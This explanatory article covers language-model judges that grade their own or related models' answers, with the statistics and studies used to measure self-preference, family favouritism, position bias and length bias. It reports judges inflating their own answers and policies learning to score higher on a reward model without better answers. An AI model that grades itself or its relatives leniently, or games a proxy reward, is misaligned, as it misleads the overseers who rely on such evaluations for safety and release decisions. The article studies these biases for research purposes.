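# AI evaluations in which the grading model is also a contestant

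## Evaluations in which the grader also competes

In many tests of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, another language model grades the answers. Sometimes the grader's own answers are among those being compared. A clear example is AlpacaEval, a benchmark (a standard test developers use to compare models) that first appeared in 2023. Its second version gives a chat model 805 instructions and compares each answer with one by OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo also judges which of the two answers is better.

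The developers warn in their documentation that automatic graders tend to prefer answers from models similar to themselves, and they advise against using the benchmark to decide whether to release a model. They also thought this was a smaller problem than the grader's bias towards long answers. Whether they were right, and whether the same holds for other set-ups, has to be tested empirically. Here, the judge is the language model that does the grading, and the contestants are the models whose answers it grades. The reference model is the fixed opponent that every contestant faces, which some papers call the "baseline" or "anchor".

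### Why models grade models

A multiple-choice exam needs no judge because it has an answer key, and computer code often needs none because a program can run it and check the output. A request for a travel blog post has no answer key. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that older automatic measures, which compare an answer with a sample answer, work badly on such open-ended requests.

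People can judge these answers, but they are slower and more expensive than a model. AlpacaEval's developers paid crowd workers about $300 per thousand comparisons, which took roughly ten hours. An early GPT-4 judge did the same work for $13.60 in under 25 minutes. It also matched the majority of human annotators slightly more often than a single annotator did, 69.2% of the time against 65.7%. Zheng and colleagues found a similar result with MT-Bench, their set of 80 two-part questions. In cases where both judges picked a winner, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time.

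Numbers like these made the practice attractive, and they also explain how judges come to grade themselves. Developers want a judge at least as able as the contestants, and only a handful of models qualify at any time. Everyone also wants to test and learn from those models, so they end up as both judge and contestant without anyone intending it.

A judge can give its verdict in several forms. In scoring, it reads one answer and gives a mark, such as 7 out of 10. In ranking, it reads several answers to the same question and puts them in order. In pairwise comparison, it reads two answers and names the better one or declares a tie. Scoring takes only one judgment per answer, but Zheng and colleagues caution that it may miss small differences and that marks may shift when the judge model changes. Pairwise comparison picks up finer differences but takes more judgments, since eight contestants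 make 28 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Comparing each contestant only with a reference model reduces the number for a hundred contestants to a hundred comparisons per question.

### Win rates and the Bradley-Terry model

The usual summary of pairwise verdicts is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers a contestant's answer to its opponent's. A contestant that wins on 483 of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions has a win rate of 60%. A model compared with its own answers scores 50% by construction (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*), so GPT-4 Turbo, the baseline, scores 50% on that leaderboard regardless of its quality.

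Win rates against different opponents do not compare directly. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, gets round this by giving each contestant a single number for its strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

The chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two strengths, so equal strengths give each side an even chance. Suppose A beats the reference model in 75% of comparisons and B beats it in 60%. With the reference model's strength set at 0, A's strength is 1.10 and B's is 0.41. The difference of 0.69 implies that A would beat B about 67% of the time, even though the two were never compared directly. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) use the formula to rank chatbots from the votes of visitors to their website, who see two answers from anonymous chatbots and choose the better one. *The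 Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains that the method is limited by two assumptions, that the comparisons are a fair sample and that if A outperforms B and B outperforms C, then A outperforms C.

In the formula, favouritism adds to the strength of whichever model the judge favours. If it adds 0.41, a contestant no better than its opponent wins 60% of the time instead of 50%. If the judge favours the reference model by that amount, every contestant's strength relative to it falls by 0.41, so A's win rate drops from 75% to 67% and B's from 60% to 50%, but the gap in strength between A and B stays the same. Rankings are therefore more reliable than win rates as long as the judge treats all contestants alike, which it may not.

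### Judges inside training

Developers can also use the same kind of verdict to train a model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe in three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect people's choices between pairs of answers and fit a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score, so that the answers people chose tend to score above those they rejected. The fitting uses the Bradley-Terry formula, with scores in place of strengths. Third, the language model, now called the policy, writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy towards answers that score higher. Lambert calls the score a proxy at best, and a policy can learn to write answers that score higher but are further from what people wanted.

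In *Constitutional AI* (December 2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, replaced human labels for harmlessness with a language model's choices. The model read pairs of answers to harmful requests and chose the better one according to a short list of written principles. The researchers mixed these choices with human choices about helpfulness, fitted a reward model to the mixture and used that reward model to train the policy. Crowd workers rated the result at least as highly as models whose harmlessness training had relied on human labels. Other researchers later removed the separate reward model. In "direct" AI feedback, one of the methods that *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) surveys, a judge marks each answer from 1 to 10 and the mark is the reward.

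### Six ways for a judge to have a stake

In the simplest arrangement, a judge ranks its own answer alongside those of its rivals. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers, including its own, with no names attached. Favouritism would distort this comparison by moving the judge's answer up and its rivals' answers down. All eight models favoured their own answers, placing them on average 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did.

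In AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the reference model that every contestant is compared with. If it favours its own answers, all the win rates come out too low. The contestants' ranking may stay the same, as in the example of A and B, but it may change if the bias lowers win rates less for contestants that write like GPT-4 Turbo.

Even when no model may grade itself, a judge may still grade models from its own family, because developers release models in series and an organiser who excludes one model may appoint another from the same series. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes an experiment in which no judge scores its own output, but judges do score models from their own family. If judges preferred their own family, those models would gain an advantage over outsiders. The problem is smaller when both contestants belong to the judge's family, since the preference should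 help them equally.

A judge may also have written a contestant's training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o answer 30,000 prompts and trained the small model Mistral-7B on the answers. GPT-4o then judged this student against another Mistral-7B trained on answers from Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The error to expect is an inflated score for the judge's own student, which they call preference leakage. They also apply the term when the teacher and judge are different models but one descends from the other or both belong to the same family. Outsiders will have trouble spotting this arrangement because most developers do not disclose their training data.

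The distortion works differently when the judge also supplies a contestant's training reward. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a model writes several answers, scores them itself and trains on the resulting preferences. Because the model wrote every candidate, a general bias toward its own text cannot affect these comparisons. However, traits it overrates earn extra reward in each round of training, and mistakes it does not detect go unpenalised. If the same judge later compares the trained model with an outside model, the trained model's win rate is likely to be too high.

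Debate is a method for supervising models on questions that the judge cannot easily answer alone. Two models argue for opposing answers and the judge decides between them. If both debaters are copies of one model, as in the self-play matches of *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), a judge's bias towards that model gives neither side an advantage. If the debaters are different models, a judge related to one of them may favour it. When that model has been assigned the false answer, this bias makes a wrong verdict more likely.

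### Self-preference, position and length

Zheng and colleagues published early figures on what they called "self-enhancement bias", a term borrowed from social psychology, in which a judge favours its own answers. They collected MT-Bench answers from six models and compared each model's win rate under language-model judges with its win rate under human judges. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the judges also favoured some models other than themselves. Because the data were limited and the differences small, Zheng and colleagues wrote that their study could not determine whether the differences reflected self-enhancement bias. They also found a controlled test hard to build, because it is difficult to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

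Part of the difficulty is defining self-preference, which is a judge's support for its own answers beyond what their quality justifies. A good model will often prefer its own answer because that answer is better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a judge is biased only if it favours its own inferior answer more often than a similarly inferior answer by another model. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) gives an example in which the choice is a matter of taste. A user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 just listed some, while GPT-4 first explained that it could not see physical objects. The human voter and GPT-3.5 both preferred the plain list, while GPT-4 preferred its own answer.

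Judges also have biases that don't depend on who wrote the answer. Position bias is the tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt, usually first. Zheng and colleagues tested for it by drawing two answers from GPT-3.5 to each question and showing them in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in only 24%. The test was severe because the two answers were often nearly indistinguishable. Position bias is easy to correct for by showing both orders or randomising the order, since a random order favours no particular contestant across many questions.

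Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a tendency to favour longer answers even when the extra words add nothing. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a list and padded each with a reworded copy of the same list. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. On AlpacaEval, the effect was large even with a GPT-4 judge: when Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo for as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%, and when they asked it to be concise, the rate fell to 22.9%. More recent judges vary. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three of five judges preferred lengthened answers, Claude slightly preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral.

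Changing the judge helps to separate self-preference from a preference for long answers, because an answer keeps its length but is no longer graded by the model that wrote it. The two effects can still overlap. A judge that favours long answers and also writes them will favour its own answers because of their length, and shuffling the order of the answers will not reveal this.

### When the verdict concerns alignment

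An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for instance whether it refuses dangerous requests or deceives its users, and there is rarely an answer key. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) describes language-model judges as the main way to evaluate safety at scale. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) observes that benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, use the judge's verdicts in place of ground truth without checking what those verdicts depend on. Readers also can't easily detect a lenient judge by comparing different laboratories' figures, because organisations use different judges, threat models and reporting conventions, according to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026).

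Release decisions also tend to depend on an absolute level of risk, so a uniform bias no longer cancels out. Suppose a laboratory will release a model only if it gives harmful answers to fewer than 2% of test requests. The true rate is 3%, but the judge is a sibling of the model and misses 40% of the harmful answers. The measured rate is therefore 1.8%, and the laboratory releases the model. The same leniency might have done no harm if the laboratory had only wanted to rank several siblings by safety.

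When a judge is used in training, the trained model learns the judge's errors. Under Constitutional AI, the policy learns the principles as the judge applies them, and Bai and colleagues acknowledged that automating supervision in this way could obscure how decisions are made. A laboratory can correct a faulty leaderboard by rerunning it with another judge, but a preference learned in training remains until someone notices it and trains it away. The judge most readily available to check for that preference may be a related model that shares it.

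## How to tell favouritism from merit

A judge that votes for itself 80% of the time is not necessarily biased, because a good model's answers often deserve to win. To separate favouritism from merit, researchers need something to compare the judge's votes with, and the results have depended heavily on what they chose. Some judges that looked heavily biased under one method showed no measurable favouritism under another.

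### Tasks with an answer key

The most direct method is to use questions with a ground truth, meaning a correct verdict that doesn't depend on any judge. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used the maths problems of MATH-500, 1,000 multiple-choice knowledge questions from MMLU, and the programming tasks of MBPP+. Eleven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, ranging in size from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, answered the questions. Each model then judged its own answers against those of the same seven opponents, seeing each pair in both orders.

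The informative cases are those where exactly one of the two answers is correct. A judge's vote for its own answer is legitimate self-preference if that answer is correct and harmful self-preference if it is incorrect. The researchers measured legitimate self-preference as a share of all the judge's votes for itself, and harmful self-preference as a share of the cases in which the judge's own answer was wrong and its opponent's was right.

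Models that were better at a task were also better at judging it. The correlation was 0.80 in maths, 0.71 on the knowledge questions and 0.90 in programming, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Better models also voted for themselves more often, and they were mostly right to do so. When Qwen2.5-72B, the largest judge, voted for its own answer on MATH-500, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

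A model can be right in 97% of its votes for itself and still vote for 86% of its own wrong answers, because the two percentages have different denominators. Suppose exactly one answer is correct on each of 200 questions, and Qwen wrote the correct one on 193 of them. If Qwen votes for itself on 190 of those and on 6 of the remaining 7, then 190 of its 196 self-votes are right (97%), but it has also voted for 6 of its 7 wrong answers (86%).

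The 86% is less reliable than it looks because it is an average that gives each of the seven opponents equal weight. Qwen2.5-72B backed its wrong answer every time against five of them, and about half the time against GPT-4o and Mistral Small. The five are weak models that seldom solve a problem Qwen gets wrong, so their 100% figures probably rest on very few cases. The broader pattern has more support. Across the eleven judges, stronger models were more likely to back their own errors in maths and on the knowledge questions, though the relationship was weaker in programming.

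Chen, Wei and colleagues also found that judges favoured their own wrong answers less often when they wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. For Qwen2.5-14B on MATH-500, the rate fell from 59.5% to 27.0%.

### Outside judges as a substitute

Most tasks that model judges grade have no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used three outside judges instead: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. None of them was a contestant or belonged to the same model family as one. The tasks were 500 AlpacaEval instructions, 500 translations from German and 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions likely to elicit false answers.

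Their measure, the DBG score, is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the outside judges give those same answers. The reasoning follows from the Bradley-Terry formula. Let d be the true difference in quality between the judge's answer and its opponent's, and let b be the bonus the judge adds for its own work. Write σ(x) for 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The judge then votes for itself with probability σ(d + b), while an unbiased judge would do so with probability σ(d). Averaged over all the instructions,

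DBG = average of [σ(d + b) − σ(d)]

If b is zero the score is zero, however good the judge's answers are.

On AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-72B if anything underrated itself against Llama-3.1-70B. It gave itself a win rate of 52.3%, while the outside judges gave it 54.5%, so its DBG score was −2.2 points. Llama, judging the same answers, gave Qwen 50.0%, and comparing only the two models' own judgments would suggest mild favouritism by Qwen.

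Answer quality still affects the DBG score, though. The bonus of 0.41 adds ten points to the judge's win rate in an even contest but only three, from 92% to 95%, when its answers are already much better. In tests against Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-32B gave itself a win rate of 62.8% where the outside judges gave it 60.2%, and the reasoning model QwQ-32B gave itself 93.0% where they gave it 92.4%. The DBG scores of 2.6 and 0.6 points suggest that Qwen2.5-32B was about four times as biased, but converting the win rates to Bradley-Terry strengths gives nearly equal bonuses of roughly 0.11 and 0.09.

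In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues concluded that larger judges are less biased and recommended using them. Against Llama-3.1-70B, the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, had a DBG score of 41.7 points, while the 14-billion-parameter version scored 2.1. This seems to contradict the answer-key experiments, where larger judges were more likely to back their own errors.

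### Unearned credit and unrecognised merit

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* defines bias as the judge's average vote for itself minus its accuracy, where accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge's answer really is better than its opponent's. The DBG score has the same form but uses outside judges' verdicts to determine which answer is better.

The average self-vote has two parts. Call the judge's self-vote L when its answer is better and U when its answer is worse. Then

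average self-vote = accuracy × L + (1 − accuracy) × U

Subtracting accuracy from both sides and collecting terms gives

bias = (1 − accuracy) × U − accuracy × (1 − L)

The first term, unearned credit, is the support a judge gives to its own inferior answers, and the second, unrecognised merit, is the support it withholds from its own superior ones.

Suppose a judge's answer is better on 60% of questions, and the judge votes for itself with probability 0.9 when its answer is better and 0.5 when it is worse. Its unearned credit is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 and its unrecognised merit is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. Subtracting the second from the first gives a bias of 0.14. We get the same result by taking the judge's average self-vote, 0.54 + 0.20 = 0.74, and subtracting the 0.60 of questions on which its answer is better.

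The two terms can cancel. If the same judge voted for itself with probability 0.8 when its answer was better and 0.3 when it was worse, both terms would be 0.12 and the bias would be zero, even though it made mistakes in both directions. A strong model can also have a high U and a small overall bias, because it has few inferior answers to over-reward. The answer-key experiments measured something close to U, while the DBG score measures the overall bias, so the two measures can move in opposite directions as models grow.

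The formula can also make a weak judge look biased. A model that cannot tell good answers from bad and chooses at random will vote for itself half the time. If its answers deserve to win only 8% of the time, its bias comes out at 0.92 × 0.5 − 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.42, even though it does not favour its own answers. The smallest Qwen model has almost exactly the same score.

### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

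To separate favouritism from poor judgment, the researchers took the cases in which the judge's answer was worse than its opponent's and recorded the probability that the judge voted for its own answer. They then replaced that answer with one from a third model that had also lost to the same opponent on the same question, and recorded the probability that the judge voted for the substitute. If several models had lost, they averaged over them. Because the question and the opponent's answer stayed the same, a judge that was merely poor at grading should be just as likely to vote for the substitute. The researchers counted only the excess support for the judge's own answer as self-preference.

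*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* applies this control to four earlier experimental set-ups, including those of both Chen teams, with 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 pairs of answers. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured, and 51% of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54.1% and the substitutes about 34%, an excess of 20.0 points in favour of its own.

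That remaining excess is large, but it comes from only 20 wrong answers. Much of the 89.6% reduction reflects a flaw in the original measure, which counts every vote for a wrong answer as bias. A judge that flipped a coin would score 50% on that measure and zero under the control. The averages also hide differences between judges. On MATH-500 the average reduction was about 99%, but seven of the eleven judges gave their own wrong answers slightly less support than the substitutes, which offset the clear excess shown by the largest Qwen models.

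The control reverses the finding about size. The researchers reused the AlpacaEval answers from *Beyond the Surface* and looked at Qwen2.5 models judging their own answers against Llama-3.1-70B's.

| Size of judge (billions of parameters) | Support for its own inferior answers | Excess over substitutes (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| 1.5 | 48.7% | −0.4 |
| 3 | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| 7 | 35.8% | 3.3 |
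| 14 | 24.9% | 9.2 |
| 32 | 22.3% | 11.9 |

The smallest model's verdicts were close to chance, and it treated other models' inferior answers the same way as its own. The larger models made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes favoured their own answers. A larger judge should therefore give better verdicts overall, but it may not be more impartial towards its own answers.

Programming gave a similar result. Before the control, Qwen2.5-3B looked like the most biased of the eleven judges, with 50.1% support for its own failed code, while Qwen2.5-72B was among the least biased at 25.8%. After the control, Qwen2.5-3B's excess was −0.4 points and Qwen2.5-72B's was 10.3, the highest of all.

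More of the excess remained on MMLU, where it was still statistically significant for seven of the eleven judges, including all five Qwen models. The largest was 23.3 points for Llama-3.3-70B, followed by 19.3 for Qwen2.5-72B. This is surprising because one might expect a multiple-choice test to leave less room for taste. The researchers suggest that the judges may be responding to styles of persuasion they acquired in training, but did not test this.

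Another possible cause is that the judge repeats its own mistake when grading. A model that calculates 7 × 8 as 54 will vote for 54 whoever wrote it, and comparing its answer with a substitute of 52 would not reveal this. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison using only substitutes with the same wrong final answer as the judge's, so that only the explanation differed. Averaged over maths, knowledge and programming, the excess went from 11.6 to 11.8 points for Qwen2.5-32B, from 12.8 to 7.9 for Qwen2.5-72B, and from 4.4 to 13.5 for Llama-3.3-70B. A shared mistake can explain part of the excess for some judges, but not the whole effect.

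The substitutes could also hide some favouritism. If a judge favours its whole model family and the substitute comes from another model in that family, the control subtracts part of the bias it is meant to measure. Leaving out substitutes from the judge's own family barely changed the results, which suggests this was not a serious problem here.

Matching answers by quality is harder on open-ended tasks, because two answers can both lose to a third without being equally bad. GPT-4 gave other models' losing news summaries about 18 to 23 points more support than its own. It may have judged its own summaries unusually harshly, but the other models' summaries may also have been better and lost more narrowly. Matching is a more convincing control in maths, where both answers are wrong.

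The excess also complicates the earlier result about reasoning. When judges reasoned before giving a verdict, it was lower for Llama-3.3-70B on MMLU (9.7 points, compared with 23.3 without reasoning) but higher for Qwen2.5-14B on MATH-500 (18.4 points, compared with −2.8). The two conditions used different numbers of wrong answers, so the comparisons are inexact, but they give little reason to expect reasoning to remove favouritism reliably.

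### Comparing judges on the same contestant

Merit can also affect the calculation when several model families judge one another. Suppose a judge from family A gives 70% of its votes to A's answers and 30% to B's. Given the same answers, a judge from family B gives 60% to A's and 40% to B's.

One way to measure favouritism is to subtract a judge's support for the other family from its support for its own, but this counts any advantage in quality as favouritism. Judge A scores 0.70 − 0.30 = +0.40, and judge B scores 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20. A looks heavily biased and B looks biased against itself, although both judges agree that A's answers are better.

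The alternative is to compare how different judges rate the same contestant. A's answers receive 0.70 from their own family's judge and 0.60 from the other. B's answers receive 0.40 from their own family's judge and 0.30 from the other. Each family therefore receives 0.10 more from its own judge than from the other.

A little algebra shows why the methods disagree. Write the support that judge j gives contestant c as

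P(j, c) = 0.5 + s(c) + f(j, c)

where s(c) is the contestant's general strength and f(j, c) is any special favour this judge shows this contestant. Both are measured as departures from an average, so they add up to zero across contestants, and the favours also add up to zero across judges. In the example, the two judges give A an average of 0.65, so s is +0.15 for A and −0.15 for B. The favour each judge shows its own family is +0.05, and the favour it shows the other is −0.05.

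For family A, the comparison within one judge is

P(A, A) − P(A, B) = 2 × [s(A) + f(A, A)] = 2 × (0.15 + 0.05) = 0.40

The comparison between judges is

P(A, A) − P(B, A) = 2 × f(A, A) = 2 × 0.05 = 0.10

Strength appears in the first result but cancels out of the second. For family B, the first formula gives 2 × (−0.15 + 0.05) = −0.20. The same pattern holds with more families, except that the multiplier changes from 2 to k / (k − 1) for k families. *Who Judges Matters* derives this result for a panel of four families, in which the comparison within one judge mostly reflected how strong each family was.

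Comparing different judges' verdicts on the same answer works well here because each judge has a fixed amount of support to divide. With marks out of 10, judges can also differ in generosity. Suppose judge A gives A's answer 9 and B's answer 8, while judge B gives them 7 and 6. Judge A marks its own answer two points higher than judge B does, but it also marks B's answer two points higher. Judge A is equally generous to both answers, so subtracting each judge's average mark removes the apparent favouritism.

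Ansari and colleagues also held the answer fixed in their medical study, because the judge's wins could have come from better answers. The self-preference they found remained after they allowed for presentation order and generosity.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the influence of writing quality by having models judge selections instead of generated text, on a task with no ground truth. When the judges did not know who had made a selection, self-preference disappeared. After the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the severity of each judge, a small bias against the judges' own selections remained. This suggests that a judge needs a cue in the text or a label to favour its own work, and that self-preference does not carry over to every task.

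### When the outside judges may be wrong

Comparing judges shows how much they disagree, but not which is closer to the truth. In the example above, judge A gives A's answers 70% and judge B gives them 60%. These scores have at least three possible explanations. If A's answers deserve 60%, judge B is accurate and judge A favours its own family by 10 points. If they deserve 70%, judge A is accurate and judge B is biased. If they deserve 65%, each judge favours its own family by 5 points.

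Adding more outside judges helps if their errors are independent and so tend to average out, but much less if they share a mistake. For example, three outside judges who all like long answers will undervalue a concise contestant, which will then look biased if it correctly prefers its own short answers. The outside judges may also be less capable than the judge they are checking. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that better problem-solvers are usually better judges, so when a strong model disagrees with weaker outside judges about its own answer, the strong model may be right.

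Chen, Wang and colleagues compared their outside judges with human annotators on 100 AlpacaEval instructions. The outside judges preferred Llama-3.1-70B to Llama-3.1-8B 66% of the time and the annotators did so 63% of the time, but the two groups agreed on only 74% of individual instructions. The three-point gap in win rates is larger than the DBG scores of the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, which were 2.1 and 2.6. Errors of that size by the outside judges could produce a DBG score of two or three points, but not one of 20 or 40.

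Human verdicts provide an independent check, but they are also noisy. In *Who Judges Matters*, the two annotators whose labels the researchers kept agreed on 66.5% of 400 pairs of answers, without knowing which models had written them. Small differences in quality could go unnoticed in such data, so some apparent favouritism could still be merit that neither the people nor the outside judges recognised.

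## Experiments that change the judge and keep the answers fixed

In a crossed design, every judge grades every contestant's answers to the same questions. Each answer gets one verdict from the model that wrote it, or from a related model, and several more from unrelated models. The text is identical each time, so a consistent gap between those verdicts must come from the judges. Most experiments of this kind have found favouritism, but its size ranges from almost nothing to several places in a ranking of eight.

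### Medical answers ranked by the models that wrote them

Ansari and colleagues had eight models rank their own and one another's answers to 620 clinical questions, with no ties allowed. They used two models from each developer, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Each judge also scored every answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness. Including follow-up tests, the study contains 13,760 judgments.

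The main measure is answer rank bias. If r(k, j) is the place that judge k gives to model j's answer, then

rank bias of j = average of r(k, j) over the seven other judges − r(j, j)

First place counts as 1, so a positive number means the judge placed its own answer nearer the top than the other judges did. If the other seven judges place an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it places it third, the bias is +2.

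The average bias was +1.22 places out of a possible seven (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). The researchers also calculated the difference in marks for the same answer and the share of rival answers that each judge ranked below its own.

| Judge | Rank bias (places) | Score bias (on the 0–5 scale) | Rival answers ranked below its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
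| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

The three measures give very different results. The panel as a whole ranked Claude Opus 5 first, and Opus gave its own answers almost exactly the marks that the other judges gave them. Yet it ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its rivals' answers, which by itself would suggest extreme favouritism. GPT-5.6 Terra marked its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did but still ranked them above 93.7% of its rivals' answers. A strict judge can do both if it marks its rivals' answers even lower. Ansari and colleagues rely mainly on ranks because every judge, strict or generous, assigns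 the same eight places.

The bias a judge can show is limited, however, because it cannot rank its own answer higher than first. Opus's win share of 99.4% means that it placed its own answer at about 1.0 on average, while the other judges placed it at about 2.0. Even if Opus had put itself first every time, its bias could hardly have exceeded the 0.97 it scored. GPT-5.6 Sol could have shown far more bias, because the other judges placed its answers at about 4.7, while Sol placed them at about 1.7. The figures therefore cannot show that Opus is a fairer judge than Sol.

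Comparing how different judges rank the same answer controls for the answer's quality but not for the judge's skill. A judge that ranked at random would place its own answer at 4.5 on average, which would look like favouritism if the answer belonged near the bottom. Poor judging could therefore explain the small biases of the two Qwen judges, whose answers the panel placed at 6.5 and 7.0. It cannot explain Sol's bias, because the other judges placed Sol's answers near the middle, where random ranking would also put them on average.

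Sol might still be right and the other seven wrong. Ansari and colleagues planned a blind review by physicians, but it was incomplete when they published, so the study doesn't show which judges agree with clinical experts. Agreement among the models is a poor substitute for that review. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) had models and people compare answers to health questions in three Indian languages. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.445 with one another and only 0.128 with people.

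However, the eight judges cannot all have ranked their own answers correctly. The places in any ranking of eight average 4.5, but the judges placed their own answers at about 3.4 on average. Some judges must therefore have ranked themselves too high, whether through favouritism or poor judgment, though a physicians' review could change which judges look biased and by how much.

The researchers then changed the instructions. For 100 questions, they removed the list of criteria, which might reward a certain style of answer, and asked only for a ranking by overall quality. The bias was +1.26 places, about the same as before, and Qwen 3.8 27B was the only judge whose result could no longer be distinguished from zero. For 200 questions, they labelled every answer with its author's name, and the bias fell slightly, from +1.24 to +1.15 places. Hiding the names therefore does little to help, because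 the judges favour their own answers even when the answers are unlabelled.

Favouritism was weaker in conversations. Each model played the doctor in 200 simulated consultations, with a Mistral model as the patient, and the judges ranked the doctors after two, four, six and eight turns. The bias stayed between +0.53 and +0.62 places, with no clear trend as the consultations got longer. The panel ranked Qwen 3.5 122B's consultations first at two turns and last at eight, but Qwen ranked its own consultations higher than the other judges did at every length.

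Longer answers did better in both settings. In the single-answer test, doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places. But judges in that test favoured their own answers less when those answers were longer than usual, while judges in the consultations favoured them more, so length does not explain both results.

### Judges grading their relatives

Ansari and colleagues also found that judges ranked their own family's answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. That average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer, so it cannot show whether Terra, for example, favours Sol. *Who Judges Matters* can show whether judges favour other models in their family because no judge in it graded its own text. The study covers four families of open-weight models, which anyone can download: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each of four judges compared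 all six pairings of families on 194 prompts in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. When the two orders produced different winners, each side received half a point.

Every family received more support from its own judge than from the other three.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Lift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
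| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

The average lift was 6.7 percentage points. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others would have given 16.0 points for Qwen and −0.4 for Yi, but that method mixes in quality. Yi's judge gave Yi slightly less than half its support, which was still more than any neutral reading of the other judges' verdicts would justify.

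Ansari's result converts to the same scale. Each place in a ranking of eight means beating one more of seven rivals, so 1.22 places is equivalent to about 17 percentage points in head-to-head win rate. That is two and a half times the increase in *Who Judges Matters*. Ansari's models were newer and graded their own text instead of a related model's, and either difference might contribute to the larger figure.

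The treatment of ties probably matters too, because the open-weight judges were very sensitive to answer order. They picked a different winner in 55.4% of pairs when the answers swapped places. Random error alone cannot produce a rate above 50%, because a judge that picks one answer with probability p in either order will disagree with itself with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. Gemma's judge changed its verdict on 78.8% of pairs, which would fit a judge that picks whichever answer comes first about 88% of the time.

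Averaging the two orders cancels position bias, but it also scores every pair whose verdict reverses with the order as a tie, which hides any family preference in those pairs. Among the pairs with a consistent winner, the lift was 21.1 points. This suggests that 6.7 points may be low for a judge with steadier verdicts, but it isn't a corrected estimate, because many more of the consistent pairs come from Qwen's judge than from Gemma's.

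To control for answer quality, the researchers added human verdicts to the regression. The two annotators they retained agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.48), and 248 of the pairs on which they agreed could be matched with the judges' verdicts. If judges favored models from their own family only because those models wrote better answers, controlling for the human verdict should have shrunk the family effect, but its coefficient rose from 0.370 to 0.382. This is evidence against quality as the main explanation, but it is limited because an unreliable measure of quality can remove only part of quality's influence.

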